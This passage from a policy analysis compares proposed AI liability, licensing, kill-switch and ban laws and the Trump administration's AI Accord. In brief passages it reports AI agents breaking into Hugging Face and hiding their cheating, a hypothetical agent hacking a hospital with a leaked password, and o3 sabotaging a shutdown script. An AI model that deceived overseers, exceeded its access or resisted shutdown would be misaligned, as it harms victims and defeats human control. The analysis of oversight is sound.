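- the system did not live up to an explicit promise the developer had made about it;
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it.

Only the last ground is strict liability. It covers foreseeable misuse as well as proper use, and the victim need not have bought anything from the developer. A victim claiming careless design would have to identify a reasonable alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill does not define.

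Victims could recover compensation for injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, along with legal fees. The US Attorney General could also seek civil penalties, though the bill sets no amount. Developers could not use contracts to waive these rights, and states could keep stronger protections.

The bill would normally hold a deployer, meaning a business that uses someone else's AI system, liable only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The deployer would also be liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Limiting liability in this way protects small businesses from paying for flaws they could not see, but it gives them less reason to supervise an agent.

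The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, endorsed the bill, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the bill's wording to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group.

Critics say the bill would slow American companies down. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that developers would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products when they could use those resources to help the United States stay ahead. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill says companies could continue developing useful AI but would have to answer for their choices. The cost to companies is hard to predict, partly because it is difficult to put a dollar value on emotional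 distress.

The bill is also too broad. It has no computing threshold, and its definition of AI covers almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations, so the maker of a spam filter would face the same rules as OpenAI. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, if the victim sued afterwards. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* warns that this could raise due-process objections. Retroactive liability cannot improve past precautions, so Congress could drop that provision without weakening companies' incentive to take precautions with future models.

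Other Republicans have taken up similar ideas. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released a discussion draft in March 2026 that contains nearly the same claims against developers and would also repeal Section 230 after two years, according to Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*. Durbin is leaving the Senate in January, so Hawley will need a new Democratic partner if he reintroduces the AI LEAD Act.

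### Two bills on AI agents

The Hugging Face breach led to two narrower proposals in October 2026. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would extend the CFAA to the developers who build agents and to the companies and people who run them, whom the bill calls operators.

Under the bill, a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, according to MeriTalk. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly" caused damage or loss through hacking. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop either of them. Crowell & Moring says the bill would also create grounds for lawsuits over hacking.

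Under the bill, a company's liability would depend on whether it took reasonable precautions against a danger it should have known about, rather than on whether it meant to break in. Developers routinely test their models' hacking ability and publish the results, so they could seldom claim ignorance. A developer that stopped testing would gain little, because "reason to know" does not require actual knowledge.

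The standard for operators is less clear. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and software has no state of mind for a court to examine. Hawley wrote in the Washington Post that users should be liable when they deploy agents recklessly, which suggests that courts should examine the user's conduct.

The bill also includes criminal penalties. Murphy said the heads of large AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time". Prison may deter an executive whose company could easily afford a fine. But experts on the panel that Keith covered warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. Imprisoning someone for inadequate safeguards is severe when specialists still disagree about which safeguards are adequate.

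Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, released the second proposal on 7 October. Her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is a discussion draft, according to Targeted News Service, so its terms may change before she introduces it. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes lawsuits for damages.

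Existing law serves third parties worst. A customer can choose another supplier, negotiate a contract or buy insurance against the risks of a known product. But if a stranger's AI agent breaks into someone's computers, the victim has no contract with anyone involved and may never have heard of the developer.

### One hacked hospital under three bills

Suppose a medical supply company buys an AI agent from a large developer and tells it to settle unpaid invoices. A hospital's payment portal rejects the agent's request. The agent finds a leaked password online, enters the hospital's network and accidentally shuts down the system that schedules operations. The hospital spends $2 million on repairs and loses $10 million in revenue. A patient whose surgery is delayed suffers a lasting injury, which a court values at $3 million. The developer's tests had shown that the agent sometimes used passwords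 it had not been given.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the patient could sue the developer. A reasonable alternative design might be a control that stopped the agent from using passwords its customer had not supplied. If that control was practical and would have prevented the break-in, the patient would have a good case for careless design, and perhaps for strict liability. The supply company would probably not remain a defendant, since it used the agent as the developer intended.

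The hospital's own claim would be weaker. The bill's definitions and headings refer to harm to businesses, but its list of private plaintiffs mentions only individuals. State attorneys general could also sue, but they could seek compensation only for individuals. Unless Congress changed the list of plaintiffs or a court read it broadly, the hospital might recover none of its $12 million.

The AI Agent Accountability Act would probably help the hospital more. The test results show that the developer knew of the danger, so the case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. If victims sued through the CFAA's existing civil claim, the hospital could seek compensation for its repairs and lost revenue. The patient's claim would be less certain, because the CFAA defines damage and loss mainly in terms of computers and the cost of an interruption. Congress would also have to override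 the CFAA's bar on suits over negligent software design, or the new duty on developers might help neither the hospital nor the patient.

The CLAIM Act's purpose applies equally to the hospital and the patient, since both are third parties harmed by an agent. How much it would help them depends on the standard of fault in the final text. If victims had to prove carelessness, the developer's test results would be central, whereas under strict liability they would need to prove only that the agent caused their losses.

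| Loss | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's $12 million | Doubtful, because only individuals are listed as private plaintiffs | Likely, if victims can use the CFAA's civil claim | Within the draft's purpose |
| Patient's $3 million | Likely, with proof of a defect or careless design | Uncertain | Within the draft's purpose |

The result under the AI LEAD Act would change if the agent had been an unreleased model that escaped during a test, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. The act's strict-liability ground and its test for a design defect both refer to the time of "sale or distribution", and the developer would not have sold or distributed the model. The Hawley–Murphy bill is more likely to cover such an escape because it concerns how companies build and run agents. A sponsor who wanted the AI LEAD Act to cover internal models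 could add "or use" in both places.

### California's SB 1047

California came close to enacting a duty of care for frontier developers in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing or materially enabling "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They would also have had to write a safety protocol, hire auditors every year and be able to shut a model down completely.

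Only the state's attorney general could have enforced the duty of care. A first violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and later violations up to 30%. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The attorney general could also have sought damages and a court order to stop dangerous conduct before anyone was hurt.

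Supporters argued that the duty added little to what California negligence law already required of everyone. Opponents, including OpenAI, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress, said the bill would discourage innovation. Developers who release their models' weights were particularly concerned because they cannot control what others later do with the models. After a round of amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

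Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold but has no general duty of care. His objection to the threshold therefore cannot fully explain the veto, although the threshold may matter less in a law with lighter requirements. Wiener has since won a seat in the House of Representatives, and Crowell & Moring reports that his federal agenda includes fines for violating independently verified safety standards.

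### Proposals that limit liability

Some legislators want to give developers more protection from lawsuits. They usually propose a safe harbour, which shields a company that meets stated conditions. Supporters say it gives companies certainty and a reason to take precautions that the law does not otherwise require.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The bill concerns AI that professionals such as doctors, lawyers and financial advisers use to serve clients. A developer would be immune from civil lawsuits over the AI's errors if it published technical documents describing how it trained and tested the model, the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and its known weaknesses. The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new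 failure. NBC News reported that the immunity would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct.

Under the bill, if a radiologist relied on a model that missed a tumour, the patient could sue the radiologist for malpractice but could not sue the developer for carelessness. Lummis argues that licensed professionals are ultimately responsible for their own advice, and that the published documents would help them choose their tools. Professionals can check individual answers, which the developer cannot do, but only the developer can fix a flaw that affects every hospital using the model. The bill would remove the developer's liability for carelessly leaving that flaw in place. The hacked hospital could still sue, because the agent was paying invoices, not helping a professional serve a client.

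Early versions of California's SB 813 offered some protection from liability to developers whose models a private body had certified. Supporters thought this would encourage companies to accept inspections that nobody could force on them. But a certificate from a lenient inspector could protect a careless developer against a victim who had no say in choosing the inspector.

Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill, would have protected frontier developers from liability for critical harms, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have covered developers that had published their safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, saying it focused on reducing serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it. Illinois lawmakers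 passed a different frontier bill, SB 315.

Under a threshold like that, a developer whose ordinary carelessness contributed to 99 deaths could have faced a lawsuit from every family, but one more death could have protected it from all of those lawsuits. Publishing a report is also a minor condition for that protection, particularly in a state that already requires one. A stricter safe harbour could require proof that the developer had followed its published safeguards and that independent testers had found them adequate.

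### Europe's choice

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, which EU member states would have had to write into their national law. Each country would have kept its own standards for negligence, but victims would have found their claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a defendant's negligence caused the AI's harmful output unless the defendant showed otherwise.

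The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Industry groups had argued that the proposal would add a layer of law on top of the EU's AI Act. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament leading work on the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer remains responsible for defects that arise from updates or continued learning under its control.

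The directive addresses the problem of evidence more directly than the American bills do. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely, though the manufacturer may rebut this presumption. But in most cases a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, whose developers often find new behaviour only after release.

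Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. In the hacked hospital example, the injured patient could claim under it, but the hospital would have to rely on national negligence law, which the withdrawn directive would have made easier to use.

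## The case for licensing and bans

A company that obeyed every disclosure, audit and liability rule described so far could still release a model without government approval. Licensing would require that approval, and a ban would prohibit the release outright. Members of Congress have proposed both since 2023, but neither chamber has passed such a bill.

### Why supporters want permission first

Reports, audits and lawsuits work best when someone can stop a harm early or repair it later. A court can make a developer pay to rebuild a hospital's computer systems, but it cannot undo a pandemic, and nobody can recall a model that has copied itself onto computers its developer does not control. An emergency order helps only if officials learn of the danger in time.

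The US government already requires permission for some dangerous products. A drug company needs approval to sell a new drug, and a utility needs a licence to run a nuclear reactor. Representative Greg Casar said that relying on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He exaggerated, since American carmakers certify their own cars, but a defective car can hurt only a limited number of people before its maker recalls it.

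Supporters also doubt that developers will stop voluntarily. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would halt or pause work if their safeguards fell behind their models, and accuses the companies of doing nothing meaningful to keep their word. Companies that have since paused some of their work would dispute that.

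Permission takes time, which has a cost. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $20 billion a year, so that a 90-day review would cost about $4.9 billion in lost benefits. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost $500 billion and that the review would halve its probability. The review is worth the delay if

probability of catastrophe × 0.5 × $500 billion > $4.9 billion

which requires a probability of about 2%. Supporters who fear human extinction would put the cost far above $500 billion, so a much smaller probability would justify the wait. People who expect a later audit to catch the same danger would give the review less credit.

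### Three licensing proposals, 2023 to 2025

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework in September 2023. Companies would have had to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. The framework set no computing threshold and did not specify what would happen if the body refused a licence, although the company presumably could not have gone ahead.

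In December 2024, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced a much more detailed bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). It covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, were available to users in the United States, and were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology or hacking. An AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would have designed a test for developers to run before release, comparing what people could do with the model and without it. If, for example, 2% of participants could plan a chemical attack unaided and 10% could do so with the model, the office would have had to judge whether the developer's safeguards adequately addressed that increase.

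The developer would have submitted its results with notice of the planned release. The head of the office, an under secretary confirmed by the Senate, could then have opened a review, to be finished within 90 days of accepting the notice. If the safeguards were inadequate, the under secretary could have prohibited the release but would have had to explain why. The developer could have asked for a second 90-day review and appealed to the Commerce Secretary, who would have had another 90 days to decide. If it used each step in turn, it might have waited about nine months for a final answer. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years.

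S. 5616 was weaker than a true licensing law because a developer could have gone ahead if the office did nothing. The bill did not expressly require developers to wait for a review to finish, though the Commerce Secretary could have set timelines by rule. It also left out internal use, and its reviews could cover only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, not loss of control.

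The bill would have helped officials find out who could train such models by requiring owners to report any data centre capable of 10^20 operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a centre would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. The bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Before deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over what the department requested, including the model's weights. A developer that broke this rule would pay at least $1 million a day. A bad test result would not itself block a release, but the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. Sen. Marsha Blackburn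 put a programme of the same name into her own AI bill, according to a summary from her office.

| Proposal | What triggers review | Who decides | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Developing a sophisticated general-purpose model or one for high-risk use | Independent oversight body | No licence; further consequences unspecified |
| S. 5616 | Notice of plans to release a model above 10^26 operations | Under secretary in the Commerce Department | No release, subject to a second review and appeal |
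| Risk Evaluation Act | Plans to deploy a model above 10^26 operations | Energy Department tests but does not approve | No power to refuse; developers that avoid testing may not deploy |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Lieu's office, 2026). The bill would require developers to be able to turn off a model, but not to get permission before releasing one. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. The computing used to develop the model must also be worth more than $100 million at cloud prices.

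The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder restriction once one of these incidents had occurred:

- the model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- the model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- the model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
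- the model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

Three of the four can happen before anyone is hurt, so the department could act sooner than a court hearing a damages claim. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force, and the request would be considered denied if the department did not respond for five days. Ignoring an order could cost $20 million a day, twice the maximum under the FRONTIER Act.

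The bill exempts incidents during "structured testing" but does not define the term. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) used the Hugging Face breach to argue for a kill switch, but OpenAI could have tried to claim the exemption for that breach. The AI Incident Reporting Act has the same problem. Congress should limit the exemption to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

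Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants to require developers to get a licence to train frontier models as well as to release them. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, relays CNBC's account of a summary of Khanna's planned bill. The bill would create a federal agency to license frontier models, regulate the advanced chips that developers use and receive reports from independent auditors working inside every frontier laboratory. Developers would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

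The bill would also ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and the agency approved the activity. Licensing training would cover dangers that S. 5616 left out, because a model can escape or help build its successor before any customer uses it.

In mid-November, Crowell & Moring still described the bill as planned. The firm also reports that Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, has called for a ban on superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

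### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced the strictest proposal on 23 September. It would permanently forbid developing or deploying superintelligence, and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call reports that companies would then submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

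Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. The sponsors' summaries give no deadline for the rules that would end the pause. A slow department could prolong the pause for years, and a president who disliked it could end it early by having the department issue weak rules.

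Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have called for a ban on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely, according to a U.S. Senate (2026) draft bill on data centres.

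### Whether current models already meet the definition

The sponsors have published two definitions. The first, in Sanders and Casar's early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second, in a later announcement reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance "across most domains". Both also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.

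Casar has also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include a system's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. Crowell & Moring lists three other abilities as part of the definition of superintelligence itself: speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without authorization, and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down.

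Current models might already meet most of these criteria:

- Matching people across a broad range of tasks: arguably met. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and models now also write software, translate and pass professional exams.
- Exceeding people across most domains: unclear. A model may beat the average adult in most school subjects and still do worse than an experienced manager at running a year-long project. The summaries do not say which people or which domains count.
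- Destroying or disempowering humanity: no public evidence that a current model could. Nobody could test this directly, so officials would have to infer it from narrower abilities such as hacking.
- Helping to design weapons: possibly met. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each added safeguards to a new model because they could not rule out that it would help someone make a biological weapon.
- Deceiving humans: met. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).
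- Modifying its own functions: met if editing its own saved instructions counts, but probably not if the model has to retrain itself unaided. Khanna said in September that AI able to train itself did not yet exist, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*.
- Speeding up AI research: met on a loose reading, because developers use models to write much of their code.
- Entering secured systems without authorization: met. MeriTalk describes break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.
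- Continuing to run despite a shutdown attempt: met in some experiments. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, although its instructions told it to allow the shutdown.

Taken literally, the looser criteria would therefore ban products that millions of people already use. If a model met a criterion for dangerous capabilities, the new department would supervise their removal, and the developer might have to retrain the model. The department would supervise the destruction of any model that met a criterion for superintelligence, so the developer might have to delete it. American courts also strike down criminal laws too vague to tell people what they forbid, and a 20-year sentence that depended on the phrase "most domains" would be open to such a challenge.

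Supporters can reply that a precise rule may be a bad one. The 10^26 threshold is clear, but it measures computation rather than danger. Laws also use broad terms such as "reasonable care" and leave agencies and courts to work out the details. This reply is persuasive for a rule that triggers a review, but much less so for one that carries a prison sentence.

A regulator could turn some of the criteria into measurements. Suppose the rule were that an agent may escape from a standard test environment in no more than one attempt in 1,000. To be 95% confident that a model met this limit, a tester who saw no escapes would need enough independent attempts, n, that

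0.999^n ≤ 0.05

which is about 3,000. That is practical for a short automated test. A model that recognised the test could still behave differently elsewhere, so passing should count as evidence of safety, not proof.

### Entrenching the largest developers

Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models, and critics suspected that OpenAI wanted protection from competitors. Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over more revenue. If a license application cost $5 million (an assumed figure), it would add 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run but 0.5% to that of a $1 billion run. A 90-day wait for approval would also hurt a start-up with one product more than a company with ten.

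A high computing threshold partly addresses this objection, because most start-ups never train a model large enough to reach it. S. 5616 also declared that its requirements should not "bar new entrants", but only as a "sense of Congress", which has no legal force. Scaling fees to revenue would help new entrants more. The problem is harder to solve with the Sanders–Casar pause, which would protect established developers if they could keep selling their current models while challengers had to stop work on theirs.

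### Development moving abroad

House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected calls for emergency AI legislation in September, saying "we will lose the race to China", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

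Sanders proposes a treaty and points out that Ronald Reagan negotiated one on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Khanna argues that China has its own reasons to agree, since a closed society has even more to fear from AI that nobody controls. But an AI treaty could be harder to verify than one on missiles, which inspectors can count, because a data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one serving customers. Inspectors would need access to computing records. The United States and China have so far agreed only to hold talks.

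The objection is much weaker against licensing than against a unilateral pause, which would stop American research while foreign developers continued theirs. A review before release delays sales but lets research continue, so American developers need not lose their technical lead. Moving overseas would not have exempted a company from S. 5616 if it still served American customers, because the bill covered any sufficiently large model available to them.

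### Whether officials could judge a model

Johnson has also said that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than developers to understand frontier AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. But under every licensing proposal, an agency would judge the models, as FDA scientists review drugs on Congress's behalf. The agency would still have to hire people who could do the work. S. 5616 would have let its office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules and borrow at least one employee from each of eight agencies. At $250,000 each, those 50 hires would have cost $12.5 million a year. The bill authorized $50 million in all, though Congress would have had to appropriate it.

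An agency that understood models poorly could approve a dangerous one, giving the public false confidence, or block a safe one that would have helped doctors or defended hospitals from hackers. Officials usually get more blame for a disaster they allowed than for a benefit they delayed, so they might refuse too often. Licensing would also give a president a way to reward friendly companies and punish critics. S. 5616 dealt with this only partly, by requiring Senate confirmation of the under secretary and an explanation for each refusal. It sent appeals to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can fire at will, and set out no procedure for taking a refusal to court.

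## The case for executive action and voluntary commitments

Trump administration officials and their allies argue that the president can manage the risks of frontier AI with his existing powers, and that developers can agree on precautions without a new law. President Biden also acted without Congress, but he required developers to report on their largest models. Trump has mostly asked them to cooperate, and his administration wants neither a licensing agency nor a ban.

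### The administration's argument

A president can revise an executive order in a day, but statutes are slow to write and change, so fixed technical rules can soon go out of date, as supporters of disclosure and audits also argue. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* makes a similar point about the agreement that six technology companies signed with Trump in September 2026.

Statutes also take time to carry out. In the earlier timetable for the FRONTIER Act, a bill signed in July 2027 would give the largest developers until April 2029 to retain an outside assessor. The companies that signed the Accord agreed to hire auditors within about three months. But Congress could set shorter deadlines. California passed SB 53 within a year of its introduction and brought it into force three months later.

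The administration also argues that binding rules could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), attributes that lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". This argument is strongest against rules that delay a product, because a foreign rival might win the lost sales. It is much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which takes some staff time but doesn't delay products.

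### Biden's Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to set reporting requirements for developers of "dual-use foundation models", as the law firm Covington (2025) explains. These were general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security or public health. Until the department wrote its own definition, the requirements applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

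Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of their red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from companies about industries important to national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to provide it can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The Commerce Department received the reports, but the order gave it no power to block a model. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had begun to require the reports. That September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

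Critics said Biden had stretched a law about wartime production to regulate software, and no court settled whether he had. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*), so the reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. Three days later he told officials to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under the order, according to the Federal Register (2025).

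In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), a later order mainly about state AI laws, Trump called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That description is hard to reconcile with the reporting duty, which let companies train and release whatever they liked, although Biden's order also covered many other subjects.

California and New York both use the order's 10^26 threshold, even though the order is no longer in force. A later president could also require the reports again without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps renewing the information-gathering part of the Defense Production Act.

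### The March framework and the June order

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation. It recommended that Congress rely on existing agencies and industry standards rather than create a new agency to write AI rules. The framework also covered child safety, copyright and the preemption of state laws. On frontier models, the White House asked Congress to make sure that national security agencies had enough technical skill to understand them. The framework was advice to Congress and imposed no requirements on developers.

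The White House went further in June, after Anthropic and others had shown that new models could find serious software flaws. Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". David Sacks and industry leaders had reportedly called him before the postponement (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump signed a narrower version, Order 14409, on 2 June.

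Under the order, developers can give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order set a 60-day deadline for agencies including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that the NSA administers classified benchmarks for the reviews. "Trusted partners" outside government can also get early access, which could let a power grid operator fix a flaw before criminals have a model that can find it.

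A developer can decline without penalty, and the order expressly disclaims any licensing or preclearance regime, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out. But a developer may feel it has little choice if it wants government contracts or fears a harsher response to refusing. The government is a large customer, and the administration used export controls against Anthropic's models that same month.

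A 30-day review need not delay a launch, because officials can examine a model while the developer finishes its own tests. But like any check tied to release, it would come too late for a model that escaped during internal testing.

### What the Accord commits companies to do

Biden's order filled 36 pages of the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls on each company to have:

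- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, for example for cyber, biological and chemical dangers;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the reports of the internal team and the auditor.

The first item covers training as well as release, so the Accord covers more of the development process than the June order does. Trump called it "morally binding", but National Law Review notes that it contains no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and creates no certification process. It also applies only to its signatories, which don't include Microsoft or Amazon, though both develop large models.

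Biden obtained similar promises in 2023 from fifteen companies, which agreed among other things to test models before release and protect their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies, including one that joined later, on what each had disclosed. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average for protecting weights was only 17%. Because the researchers used public evidence, a company that kept good security measures secret would have scored badly. Even so, the public could not tell whether most of the companies had kept that promise.

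The Accord's auditors could help with this if they are competent and independent, but the text does not specify who qualifies as an auditor or what an audit must cover. Two companies could both say they had an external auditor even if one hired specialists to attack its models for three months and the other hired a firm to confirm that its safety team held weekly meetings.

People who audit technology companies have made this criticism themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work for firms that would benefit from demand for accredited audits, but the problem they describe is real, as the accounting industry found with Enron. California enacted laws in October that create a process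 for validating AI auditors (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The signatories could use that process.

### What the Accord has produced

Administration officials met all six signatories of the Accord on 3 December (xAI attended as SpaceX) and announced a schedule, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form their internal teams, hire their external auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance.

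These dates make the Accord easier to judge, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether each company has named an auditor. The announcement, as CNA reported it, included no promise to publish audit results and no date for the first audit, so a company could meet every deadline before an outsider had examined any of its models.

Suppose a signatory has not hired an auditor by the deadline at the end of January. The White House can criticise it, and agencies can buy from its competitors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies for deceiving consumers, might also have a case if the company had told customers that an auditor checked its models. It would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. For a first offence, the FTC would usually obtain an order to stop, with fines only if the company disobeyed. It would be hard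 for the FTC to sue a company that admitted it had missed the deadline.

### The Super Intelligence Force

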